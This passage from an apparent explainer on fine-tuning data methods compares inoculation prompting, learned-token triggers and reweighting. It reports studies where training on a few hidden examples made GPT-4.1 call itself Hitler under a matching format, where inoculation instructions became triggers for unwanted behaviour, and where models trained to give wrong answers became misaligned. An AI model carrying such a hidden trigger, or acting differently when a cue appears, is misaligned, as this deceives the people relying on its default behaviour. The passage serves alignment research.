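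Inoculation can make a behavior more common when the inoculation instruction is present than it would have been without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, hidden among about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same answer format as the 90, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, most models almost never called themselves Hitler by default, but they did nearly every time the instruction was present. In some models, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behavior, so the trigger depended partly on the words the two instructions shared rather than on their meaning.

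The trigger is weaker when the bad responses come from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation instruction present, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned when another model had written the training responses, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. The instruction already makes a model's own responses likely, so the model has less to learn from them. Including written-out reasoning in the training data also helped in DeepSeek-V3.1. These differences may partly explain Anthropic's better results, because its models trained on their own responses and reasoning.

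*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a trigger that nobody can type, a new token that the model learns during training. When users typed the original label, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after ordinary inoculation, compared with at most 8% after training with the new token. On OLMo, training with the new token also removed some behavior that the developers wanted to keep.

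A learned token doesn't always remove the trigger. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), mentioning a quarantine in the prompt raised misalignment from 21% to 51%. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead leaves the instruction out of some examples. On average, this preserved more of the wanted behavior and reduced the unwanted behavior, but not in all six settings.

### When reweighting is the better choice

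Rewriting an example requires knowing a better response, which is fairly easy for abstention, refusal and medical mistakes but harder for a political stance, a matter of taste or a technical question that nobody on the team can answer reliably. Luo and colleagues describe their method as most natural for behaviors with clear aligned and opposed responses. Without a trustworthy correction, downweighting or deleting a doubtful example is safer than replacing it with a guess.

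Reweighting is also appropriate when the responses are good but their proportions are wrong, as in Shi and colleagues' medical mixtures. Rewriting can introduce off-target shifts, as the newer Gemini model's responses did in Google DeepMind's experiment. A developer who values the style or variety of human-written responses may therefore prefer to reweight them. When the problem is in the prompt, such as when it contains someone's private data, a new response doesn't help and the developer should delete the example.
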